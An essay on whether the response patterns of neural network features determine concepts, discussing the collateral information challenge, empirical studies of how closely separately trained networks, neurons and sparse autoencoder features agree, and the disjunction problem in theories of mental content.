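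The person who thinks rocks are more animate than turtles is a similar case. Fodor and Lepore extend it by supposing he also thinks rocks are about as abstract as numbers. At some point it becomes hard to believe that he has the ordinary concept of a rock, but the space doesn't show where that point is. They also note that people can agree on the dimensions but weight them differently. Two people may both consider literacy when they think about philosophers and engineers, but one thinks it matters mainly for philosophers and the other mainly for engineers.

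Laakso and Cottrell's method can measure such differences as long as both systems receive the same stimuli. But the measurement doesn't distinguish a difference in people's concept of Nebraska from a difference in what they know about Nebraska. B's response to chip 3 raises the same problem, since it could be part of B's concept of green or a by-product of its training examples.

Calvo Garzón argues in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (2003) that Churchland can't use Laakso and Cottrell's results to answer that challenge. He explains why in an earlier thesis, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (1999). All the encodings came from the same samples, and all the networks learned the same task, so the experiments didn't compare networks with different training histories. He reports that Cottrell agreed the simulations weren't meant to address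 this problem.

This is a fair criticism of Churchland, who took the results as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. It doesn't show that the method is unsuitable, because the method can compare networks trained on different data as long as they are given the same test stimuli after training.

### Learning to add from different examples

Calvo Garzón illustrates what such a comparison would involve with a small network that adds two numbers. It has two input units, two hidden units and one output unit. Each input is a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 0.5, so there are 36 possible pairs. A network can learn to add all of them from only five, such as pairs with sums of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, because these cover the whole range. He calls this an *inductively robust* training regime.

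In an *inductively weak* regime, the examples are less representative, so the network needs more of them. Of the 14 pairs he lists, 12 have sums between 0.2 and 0.4. A dog breeder's experience is robust, while someone who has met only a few dogs has had weak training, even if they have eventually learned to recognise dogs just as well.

Calvo Garzón expects two robustly trained networks to have similarly arranged hidden responses, even if they learned from different examples. He expects a low correlation between a robustly trained network and a weakly trained one, although both have learned the same task. He argues for this without measuring the hidden layers of such networks, and his own example doesn't make it obvious.

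One network's hidden layer could keep only the sum, so that all 36 inputs lie along a line, while another's could copy each of the two numbers into its own hidden unit. Both networks could add perfectly. The distance between (0.1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1) would be zero in the first network and about 0.42 in the second. Over all 630 pairs of inputs, the two networks' distances would have a correlation of about 0.60. The correlation would be even lower if the second network placed inputs with the same sum further apart.

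So two networks can add equally well and still arrange their inputs differently, which supports Calvo Garzón's general point. But both arrangements work for every input, so each is compatible with both sets of examples. If two networks did differ in this way, the cause could be their starting weights rather than the examples.

Townsend's networks provide some evidence about the effect of different training data. He compared networks that had learned five hues from the 627 samples with networks that had learned ten hues from the 1,269. The inputs differed in resolution, and half of the categories in the larger set were missing from the smaller one. Yet on the samples common to both sets, the distances had an average correlation of 0.90 for hue, 0.95 for lightness and 0.75 for saturation.

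So different training data don't always produce very different arrangements. But both of Townsend's datasets cover a wide range of colours, so they resemble two robust regimes, for which Calvo Garzón also predicts high agreement. A stricter test would train one group of networks on a wide range of colours and another mostly on, say, dull greens, then compare the two groups, provided they classify equally well.

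The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks, uses grandmothers to illustrate the challenge. People know such different things about their grandmothers that, according to the entry, the measured similarity between two people's concepts of a grandmother is bound to be very low. This claim is too strong, because the similarity depends on the stimuli used. Photographs of one's own grandmother would probably produce very different responses in different people, but sentences such as "A grandmother is a parent's mother" might not. The entry is more convincing when it adds that the problem affects any theory that defines meaning by functional relations between brain states, and that nobody has yet worked out a successful theory of concepts.

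### Separating meaning from information

The challenge would disappear if we could set collateral information aside. Fodor and Lepore consider a distinction between *analytic* truths, which hold because of what words mean, and *synthetic* truths, which hold because of how the world is. "A grandmother is a parent's mother" would then contribute to the concept, while "My grandmother lives in Leeds" would not. But Quine argued against this distinction, and Churchland rejects it too. It is also hard to find a counterpart in a network's training, because backpropagation doesn't treat some labels as definitions and others as further information.

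Fodor and Lepore also consider empiricism, the view that all concepts are built from sensory ones. On this view, people with similar senses would have the same basic dimensions, whatever else they had learned. Fodor and Lepore find this deeply implausible. Even if it were true, shared dimensions would not be enough for shared concepts. Townsend's hue and lightness networks received identical readings but arranged the samples very differently.

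Shea replies to Calvo Garzón that differently arranged clusters can have the same content, since on his theory a cluster's content doesn't depend on its distance from other clusters. The breeder and the novice can both have a cluster for dogs, even if the breeder's is much closer to the cluster for wolves. This answers the challenge for networks that form clear clusters, but it gives up the relational version of the response-pattern thesis. Someone who wants to keep that version has to accept either that content comes in degrees or that the breeder and the novice have different concepts.

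### Similar contents instead of the same content

If content comes in degrees, two people can have very similar concepts of Nebraska despite their different beliefs about Guadalajara. This fits the evidence well, since correlations also come in degrees. Shea points out that identical content would then be the limiting case, in which Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives a correlation of 1. One could produce it by training two copies of a network with the same starting weights on the same samples in the same order. This hardly ever happens in practice, so explanations would have to rely mostly on similar content.

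If similarity is the share of chips on which two features agree, all three versions of B score 75%, because each agrees with A on three of the four chips. But one version seems to have A's concept, one seems to have a different concept, and the third is an open case. A finer measure might change the score, but it wouldn't explain why the same amount of disagreement can matter so much more in one case than in another.

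Counting concepts as the same when they are similar enough doesn't help. A network D could have a "green" feature that is active on all four chips. D's feature would agree with B's on three chips and with A's on only two. If 75% agreement were enough for sameness, A and B would have the same concept, and so would B and D, but A and D would have different concepts. This is contradictory, since two concepts that are both the same as B's must be the same as each other.

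Fodor and Lepore think that similarity of content is also not enough to explain behaviour. If someone wants a diamond and believes that a shop sells diamonds, this helps explain why he goes there. If what he wants is only similar to what he believes the shop sells, the explanation may fail. For example, he may believe that the shop sells zircons, which are similar to diamonds, but not want a zircon. A defender could reply that explanations based on very similar contents would nearly always be right. That seems plausible for many purposes, but not where a small difference matters most, as when someone is buying an engagement ring.

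They also object that similarity can't explain how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence. "Cat" is similar in meaning to part of "The leopard is on the mat", since cats and leopards are both felines. Part of that sentence is similar to part of "The explosion caused a lot of damage", since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But "cat" isn't similar to any part of the sentence about the explosion. The example is less damaging than it looks, because it first compares things as felines and then as dangers. A theory that always used the same measure of distance would not allow that switch, but it would still have to explain how a sentence gets a definite meaning from words that each have only a range of similar meanings.

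Fodor and Lepore expect Churchland to reply that his theory isn't meant to serve every purpose of a traditional theory of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most connectionists who favour similarity do reject much of what such theories assume, and hope to develop an alternative. Until they have one, it is hard to judge how much they would lose by giving up sameness.

### Different training, different concepts

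A defender of the response-pattern thesis could instead accept that differently trained networks usually have different concepts. This is clearly right for Townsend's hue and lightness networks, and natural for networks whose teachers disagree about chip 3. It also lets the thesis require identical response patterns for identical concepts, so the defender doesn't have to decide how similar two patterns must be.

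If response patterns individuate concepts, people and networks with different histories could rarely disagree about anything. When a breeder says that an animal is a dog and a novice says that it is a wolf, they seem to contradict each other. But if their concepts of a dog differ because they have met different animals, both could be right. A defender of the view can reply that both are trying to classify the same animals, or that both intend to use "dog" as other people do. Either reply explains what they have in common by something other than their responses.

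Learning would also become hard to describe. When someone finds out from a map how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, we ordinarily say he has learned something about Nebraska. On the relational version of the thesis, if the discovery changes the distances between his concept of Nebraska and his other concepts, he has replaced that concept with a new one. Similarly, engineers might train a classifier on another thousand photographs of dogs and find that its "dog" feature becomes slightly less active for wolves. They couldn't say it had got better at recognising dogs by the standard of its old concept, because the improved feature would no longer have that concept.

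## How closely separately trained networks agree in their responses

If separately trained networks nearly always responded alike, they would seldom have different concepts under the response-pattern thesis, and its awkward consequences for disagreement and learning would seldom arise. Researchers have measured how closely such networks agree. The thesis is most favoured when the networks share the same design, labels and training examples and differ only in their random starting weights.

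### Image classifiers with different starting weights

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained ten copies of a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The copies received the same images in the same order and reached accuracies between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each layer, the researchers measured the distances between its responses to 1,000 test images, then correlated these distances between pairs of networks, as Laakso and Cottrell had done. They squared the correlation to get the share of the variation in one network's distances that the other's account for.

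Agreement was close in the first layer and fell with depth. In the final layer, the shared variation was only 44%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.66, compared with about 0.93 for Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks with the same encoding. The shared variation fell to 71% in a second design and to 62% in AlexNet, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet. The result also depends on the distance measure. Comparing activation patterns by their correlation gave the 44% figure, while using straight-line distances gave 74% for the same layer.

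Most of the disagreement was about individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged each network's responses to the 100 images in a category and compared only the distances between the ten averages, the agreement rose from 44% to 88%. So the copies arranged the categories in much the same way but placed a particular photograph of a dog differently among the other dogs. The training labels don't determine its position there, because every dog has the same label. The copies may well share their concepts on Shea's theory, which treats the whole cluster of dogs as one vehicle, but they don't share them on the strict relational version of the thesis.

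The copies' agreement was highest after the first pass through the data and fell as their accuracy rose. Dropout, a common technique that switches off a random share of the units during training, raised the agreement in the final layer to about 65%, so some of the disagreement depends on the training method.

### Neurons in language models

Distances can match even when individual neurons don't, so comparing neurons is a stricter test. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across five versions of GPT-2 medium with the same design and training data but different starting weights.

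For each of the 98,304 neurons in one version, the researchers searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. Because the best of so many candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations within each layer, and subtracted the new best correlation from the original. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.75 before mixing and 0.2 after, its *excess correlation* is 0.55.

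Only 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) had an average excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in another small model, Pythia-160M, and 4.2% in the smaller version of GPT-2. The neurons above 0.5 usually had clear descriptions. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron that was most active on the letter itself and less active on tokens that begin with it. Another neuron was active almost only after a comma.

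Gurnee and colleagues concede that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, show how much depends on the choice. In five versions of the small GPT-2, three quarters of the way through training, the results were:

| Excess correlation above | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.4% |

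Someone who counted shared concepts in this way would find nearly five times as many with the lowest threshold as with the highest.

Nandan and colleagues also removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than removing all the others did. This is surprising, since the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and it would be good to see the result repeated. All the models in both studies are small by current standards. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the share of universal neurons falls as models grow, but they leave this open.

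### Autoencoders trained on the same network

Sparse autoencoders were meant to find better features than single neurons, but their features also change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the activations of one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in the autoencoders' starting weights. An algorithm then paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity of the pairs.

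Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each feature has one direction for computing its activation and another for rebuilding the layer's activations. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared if both directions match it to the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. The share was 30% with 131,000 features and a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight, and some of these unmatched features had good descriptions.

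Pythia never changed, so the mismatch comes from the method of finding features, not from a difference between networks. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful division of the activation space, not a complete list of the features a network uses.

Later work confirms the instability, but its size depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at one sparsity setting, 56% at a second and almost none at a third. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, the share of features that strictly matched the reference's rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million,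 though reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's even with 5 million.

Two autoencoders can evidently perform the same task with different features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features will agree as the training data grows if, among other conditions, only one set of features is best for the training objective. If several sets are equally good, more data may not make them agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that separate training runs can recover the same subspaces without recovering the same features.

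Two runs can learn different features that describe the same space equally well. In a cube-shaped room, for example, one run's features might point along the length, width and height, while a feature from another run points from a corner of the floor to the opposite corner of the ceiling. That diagonal feature has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the first three, so it counts as unshared. But together with two more features at right angles to it and to each other, it can describe every position in the room as well as the first three can.

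Cosines also don't compare response profiles directly. Two directions can be 60 degrees apart and still give the same values on every text, if the layer's activations never vary in the dimension that separates them. For both reasons, a low share of matching autoencoder features is weak evidence that two networks have different concepts.

### Different images and different tasks

Mehrer and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping the network's design fixed. Networks that learned the same categories from entirely separate sets of photographs agreed about as well as networks trained on the same photographs from different starting weights. This suggests that the choice of photographs has little effect on agreement as long as the categories stay the same and the samples are large. The study doesn't isolate the effect of design, because it compares networks only with others of the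 same design.

Most comparisons vary several things at once. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training data. The models that did well on a wider range of tasks had more similar responses. This is compatible with Mehrer and colleagues' finding that their networks became less alike as accuracy rose, because those networks learned a single task. Many different arrangements of the images can satisfy one task, but fewer will suit many tasks at once.

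Huh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with two networks, one trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. Researchers in that experiment used a simple learned layer to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other, and the combined network still performed well. This tests whether one network can use another's responses, which is different from whether the responses match.

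### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues think the convergence goes much further. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's comparison of what we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave. They expect larger networks to be better at finding the best representation, and they think networks' general preference for simple solutions will move them towards the same one.

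Their main test compares vision models with language models. They took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave each picture to the vision model and its caption to the language model, which can't process images. For each picture, they listed the ten others closest to it in the vision model and the ten whose captions were closest to its caption in the language model. The score is the share of the ten that appears on both lists, averaged over all the pictures. If the lists share two pictures on average, the score is 0.2. Unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

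Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

If the agreement were strong, the relational version of the response-pattern thesis would imply that a vision model and a language model can share concepts. That would fit research on colour concepts in people born blind. Huh and colleagues also report that the distances between colours in language models resemble those in human perception. However, their mathematical argument for convergence assumes that each modality preserves all the information about the underlying event. They admit this is unrealistic, since it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

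Other objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts a weaker claim about alignment, but argues that networks' representations can't be converging to a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what fixes a representation's content. Both papers are mainly about what agreement would mean, while other recent work examines how much agreement there is.

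### Later tests of the hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores can rise with a model's size for reasons that have nothing to do with what it represents. If a layer has many units and researchers use few inputs, some measures give even unrelated layers a high score. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which for models with 24 and 32 layers is the highest of 768.

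To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues pair each picture with a random caption, find the best score again, and repeat the process many times. They take the value τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed and treat it as zero. An observed score *s* above τ then becomes

calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

The correction reduced the correlation between language model ability and a common measure of the overall arrangement from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. So better models agree more on which items are close together, but the evidence that they agree more on the distances largely disappears. This counts against the relational version of the thesis, which requires the distances to match.

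But the nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures may not be very near. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, the vision model may match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make.

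*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but a tiny fraction of 15 million, so the test becomes much stricter. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that the overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap between models of the same modality didn't fall in the larger collection. It seems more likely that image and text models agree on broad categories but differ on the details within them.

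Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement no longer rises with ability in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge test scores and agreement was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pictures, and 0.66 when the captions were detailed descriptions written by people. They found no significant link between agreement and scores on a mathematics test, although Huh and colleagues had reported that models with higher agreement did better on the same test.

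Herbst and colleagues also compared models of the same modality, which helps to put the figure of 0.16 in context:

| Models compared | Items searched | Overlap of ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and language (Huh and colleagues) | 1,024 | up to 0.16 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.008 |
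| Vision and language (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | up to 0.143 |
| Two vision models (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | up to 0.538 |
| Two language models (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | about 0.5 |

With better captions, the agreement between vision and language models rose above 0.3, so poor captions caused some of the original gap. But even two vision models share only about half of their nearest neighbours. A thesis that requires an exact match would therefore fail even for networks with the same kind of input.

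### High scores from different properties

Two networks can also agree closely while relying on different properties of the input. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that some datasets produce high similarity scores for systems that work quite differently. In an invented example, network A responds to the shape of an animal or object, while network B responds only to the brightness of a spot in the corner of the picture.

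| Picture | Response of A | Response of B | Response of B after swapping the spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Poodle | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Cat | 3 | 40 | 10 |
| Truck | 9 | 100 | 40 |

At first, every distance in B is ten times the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation between them is 1. Swapping the spots between pictures lowers the correlation to −0.28. The distances correlate at first because pictures with similar shapes also have spots of similar brightness, even though the spots look nothing like the shapes.

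A defender of the thesis can answer that the response profiles do differ if *S* includes the pictures with swapped spots. But researchers will test such cases only if they think of them, as with the hospital's markings on the chest X-rays, and a high score on the original pictures gives them no reason to look for them.

*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* applies the point to comparisons between networks and the visual cortex. Researchers often describe networks with high similarity scores as good models of biological vision, although these networks fail to account for most psychology experiments on vision. Using several similarity measures may not help either. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures pick out different mechanisms, and that nothing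 determines which of them matter for recognising objects.

### Model metamers

*MAME*, a paper on finding *metamers* using human feedback, defines them as inputs that differ physically but that a given system processes as equivalent. Metamers can reveal that two features differ even when their activations match on ordinary inputs. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, and feature *f* adds them while feature *g* doubles the first. If the two numbers are always equal in natural inputs, *f* and *g* always have the same activation on those inputs. But (2, 0) and (0, 2) are metamers for *f*, which has the activation 2 for both, and not for *g*, which has the activations 4 and 0.

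Anyone who has a network's weights can look for its metamers, for example by starting with noise and adjusting the pixels until the activations match those for a photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to compare artificial networks with people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Inputs that are equivalent for one network need not be equivalent for a person or for another network.

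Metamers make *S* even harder to choose. Restricting *S* to natural inputs excludes them, but then *f* and *g* have the same content even though they do different calculations.

### How much disagreement to allow

Networks that differ only in their starting weights disagree to some extent. If having the same content requires identical response profiles, almost no two networks share a concept, and hardly any two people do either. A defender can accept this, but then the thesis doesn't explain what two dog classifiers have in common that a dog classifier and a spam filter don't. Allowing some tolerance is more natural, but sameness within a tolerance can lead to contradictions, as it did for networks A, B and D. The defender also needs a basis for choosing the tolerance.

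Chance agreement is a clear baseline, and Gröger and colleagues set it as the zero of their scale. But agreement above chance shows only that two sets of responses are related. A feature for dogs and a feature for mammals would easily agree more than chance, though they represent different concepts. Gröger and colleagues also say that similarity "has no ground-truth scale".

Another way to choose a cutoff is to look for a gap in the data. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of their matched features formed a high group and a low group, which makes a cutoff between the two less arbitrary, and its exact position matters little. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same cutoff of 0.7 for other autoencoders, but their features may not have a similar gap. For single neurons, Nandan and colleagues' figures fall steadily from 11.3% to 2.4%, with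 no obvious place for a cutoff.

Retrained copies could also set the standard, so that two networks share a concept if they agree as well as copies with different starting weights do. This standard allows for the variation that training produces anyway, but it depends on the network's design and how distance is measured. Mehrer and colleagues' copies agreed at 44% in one design and 71% in another, and the lower figure rose to 74% with a different measure of distance. A design whose copies varied more would have a more lenient standard for no good reason. The proposal also assumes that the copies share their concepts, which is part of what the thesis is supposed to determine.

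A single figure also doesn't show which inputs the networks respond to differently. Suppose that 5% of photographs show dogs and 0.25% show wolves. One feature is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, while another is 1 for dogs and wolves and 0 for everything else. Their correlation is 0.97, far above any threshold in these studies, yet their activations differ on every wolf.

The most reasonable tolerance would ignore differences that don't affect what the network does. A slightly higher activation for a feature in one network than in another seems harmless if both networks still give the same answer, but not if it decides whether a farm's alarm goes off for a wolf. This standard isn't arbitrary, but it depends on how the network uses the feature, so a defender who adopts it can no longer say that the response profile alone determines whether two features have the same content.

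## Telling a mistaken response from a different concept

A person may mistake a cow for a horse at night. Similarly, a feature in an image classifier that is active for horses may also be active for a dark photograph of a cow. One could say that the feature represents horses and has responded wrongly, or that it represents "horse or cow at night" and has responded correctly. The response profile is the same either way, so we can't use it to determine which concept the feature represents.

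The response-pattern thesis is about when two features represent the same thing, not what they represent. But a natural reason for believing it is that a feature represents whatever activates it, and on that view no response is ever mistaken. Even without that view, the thesis implies that two features with the same response profile respond mistakenly to exactly the same inputs.

### The disjunction problem

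Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the unwanted content has an "or" in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. It affects any theory on which an internal state represents horses if and only if horses always cause it. If a cow also causes the state, the theory implies that the state represents horses or cows. According to the encyclopedia's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), this means that any response that might have been an error no longer counts as one once it occurs.

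*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, applies the problem to interpretability research with the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also for an impersonator. The correlations alone give no reason to call the second response a mistake. The dialogue warns that researchers looking for a feature that is active if and only if horses are present may not find one. The network sometimes mistakes other things for horses, so its real horse feature would seem to represent several unrelated things.

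A comment under the dialogue adds that the researcher's tools may be at fault, as they probably were when an autoencoder's feature for words beginning with S stayed at zero on "short".

A theory of content also has to exclude some causes that don't produce errors. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog when no dog is present. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, that person has no false belief, yet the question isn't part of what the thought represents. A dog feature in a language model could respond to the same question.

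Another commenter suggests that the label should have been "looks like a horse at night", which is true of the cow, so the response was not a mistake. But if we accept that features are never wrong, training can never improve a feature and can only replace it with a different one, as with the dog feature that became less active for wolves.

### Kripke and the disposition to make mistakes

Saul Kripke raised a related problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. What makes it true that by "plus" he means addition, and not another function that Kripke calls *quus*? The handout *Meaning and Rule-Following* gives the definition:

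x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All his past answers fit both functions. One reply is that he means addition because he would have answered 125, not 5, if asked for 68 + 57. Jackman calls this view dispositionalism and discusses Kripke's objections to it. The response-pattern thesis, with all possible inputs in *S*, is a version of the same idea, since it counts the activations a feature would have as well as those it has had.

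Kripke objects that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many sums, while addition covers infinitely many. This objection matters less for an image classifier, because its inputs have a fixed number of pixels with a limited range of values, and it has a definite activation for every combination.

He also objects that people are disposed to make mistakes, and the objection applies equally to networks. Suppose a man regularly forgets to carry, and so would answer 115 when asked to add 68 and 57. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function whose value for those numbers is 115, and his answer is correct. We would rather say that he means addition and does it badly. But if our only reason for discounting his answer is that he means addition, we have assumed what the dispositions were supposed to explain.

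The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that one can put the problem in terms of concepts as well as words. *The Rule-Following Considerations* treats it as indisputable that actual use alone can't determine meaning, but calls Kripke's rejection of dispositions controversial. A defender of dispositions needs a way to exclude the mistaken ones without first assuming what the person means.

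### Responses under ideal conditions

One proposal is to count only responses under good conditions. The philosopher Dennis Stampe suggested something like this in 1977. A tree with twelve rings is twelve years old if conditions have been normal, but a very bad season may leave no ring. On this proposal, if only horses activate the feature in clear daylight photographs, it represents horses, and its response to the cow at night is a mistake.

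Fodor's most serious objection is that determining a feature's content by its responses in daylight doesn't explain why the feature still represents horses in the dark. It might represent "horse" by day and "horse or cow" by night. To rule that out, one needs a reason to treat daylight as the condition that determines content.

Researchers usually need to know what a feature represents before they can say which conditions are ideal for it. Daylight is ideal for recognising horses, but a feature for lit headlights would probably do better at night.

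### Dretske's learning period

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that learning fixes a concept's content. For example, a teacher trains someone in good light to tell dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and other lookalikes. Learning ends once one of the learner's internal states has acquired the function of responding to dogs. If that state later responds to a fox, the response is an error.

Fodor objects that learning has no clear end, since a child goes on using a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time. This is less of a problem for a network, because its weights stop changing when engineers stop training it, although the engineers may later resume training.

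His more damaging objection is that a fox would have caused the same response if the learner had met one just before the end of training. So why not say that the learner acquired the concept "dog or fox"?

Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error, allows a partial answer. Suppose a feature has the activation *z*, and the network's estimate that a picture shows a horse is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With the usual measure of error, the rate at which the error changes with *z* is

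p − y

where *y* is 1 if the label is "horse" and 0 if it isn't. For the cow at night, let *z* be 2, so that *p* is 0.88. If the picture is in the training set with the label "cow", the rate is 0.88, and the update pushes *z* down. With the label "horse" the rate is −0.12, and the update pushes *z* up slightly. So although the feature would have responded to the cow during training, training would also have corrected the response.

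But such a picture doesn't affect any update unless it is in the training set. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that even the best possible predictor has definite values only for inputs with some probability of occurring. To know how training would have treated the cow, we have to ask which label an annotator would have given it. Fodor makes a similar objection to Dretske's theory, which was supposed to explain content without relying on a teacher's intentions.

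On Dretske's definition of tracking, a state *indicates* horses only if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of a horse is 1 whenever the state occurs. If 20 of the 100 dark pictures that activated the feature in training showed cows, then even during training the feature indicated "horse or cow" in the dark, which is the content the theory was meant to avoid.

### Asymmetric dependence

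Fodor's own solution doesn't rely on training. He observes that cows at night activate the feature only because horses do. If horses stopped activating it, cows at night would stop too, but horses would still activate it if cows at night stopped. On his theory of *asymmetric dependence*, a state represents horses if it is a law that horses cause it and every other cause depends on that law, without the law depending on the other causes. This dependence must hold while the state represents horses, so it doesn't matter which cause came first.

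In a network, we can disable one response and see what happens to the others. Suppose a feature adds the evidence from two earlier features, one for a horse-like outline and one for a mane, and is active when the sum is above 1. A horse activates both earlier features, but the cow at night activates only the one for the outline.

| Weight on outline | Weight on mane | Activation for a horse | Activation for the cow at night |
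|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

Setting the outline weight to 0 removes the response to the cow and leaves the response to horses, as Fodor's theory requires. Setting both weights to 0 removes both responses, which also fits the theory. But changing the mane weight to −2 removes the response to horses and leaves the response to the cow. So whether the response to the cow depends on the response to horses varies with how we remove the response to horses. Fodor needs a rule for choosing how to remove it, and the rule can't be to choose whichever way makes "horse" the content.

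Critics have made the same complaint about brains. Many things could presumably cause a given pattern of firing, and it is hard to see why foxes could cause it only because dogs can, unless the pattern already means "dog". An electrode could produce it whether or not dogs did, and researchers can similarly set a feature's activation by hand. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that the dependence has to hold under the laws that govern actual thinkers, not just in imagined cases.

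### Teleosemantics

*Teleosemantics* bases its standard of correctness on biological function. On the usual account, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that led to their selection. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Making a thumping noise isn't a heart's function, because the noise doesn't explain why animals with hearts survived. On this view, a feature can represent horses because its function is to track them, and it misrepresents a cow when it responds to one, because it has failed to perform that function.

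The main versions differ over which part of the history matters. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the representation. Snapping at small, dark, moving things has fed frogs when those things were food, so for Millikan the frog's signal represents food. Karen Neander looks at what the frog's visual system was selected to respond to. That system can't detect nutritional value, so on her theory the signal represents something small, dark and moving. On Shea's 2018 theory, a component represents what it correlates with, or mirrors in its structure, if that relation helps explain how the system achieves results that selection or learning has stabilised.

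Millikan's theory avoids the difficulty with Dretske's strict definition, since the signal has to match food only often enough to have benefited frogs. But the main weakness of teleosemantics as a standard of error is that two theories can accept the same history and still disagree about which signals are wrong. If the frog snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet, its signal is wrong on Millikan's theory and right on Neander's.

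The same dispute can arise over a classifier. Freiesleben cites a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose that every wolf in training stood on snow, and that a feature responds only to the snow. An account like Millikan's would say that the feature represents wolves, because the presence of wolves explains why its responses reduced the error. Neander's account, if extended to this feature, would say that it represents snow. Responding to a husky on snow would be a mistake on an account like Millikan's, but not on this extension of Neander's.

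### Errors as bad predictions

Another commenter on the LessWrong dialogue rejects functions and proposes that a response is mistaken when it leads to bad predictions. Suppose someone shines a torch on the animal. If the feature's activity led to a confident prediction of a horse, the response was mistaken. If it led to a prediction of brown fur with 50% probability and black and white patches with 50% probability, the feature may represent "horse or cow at night".

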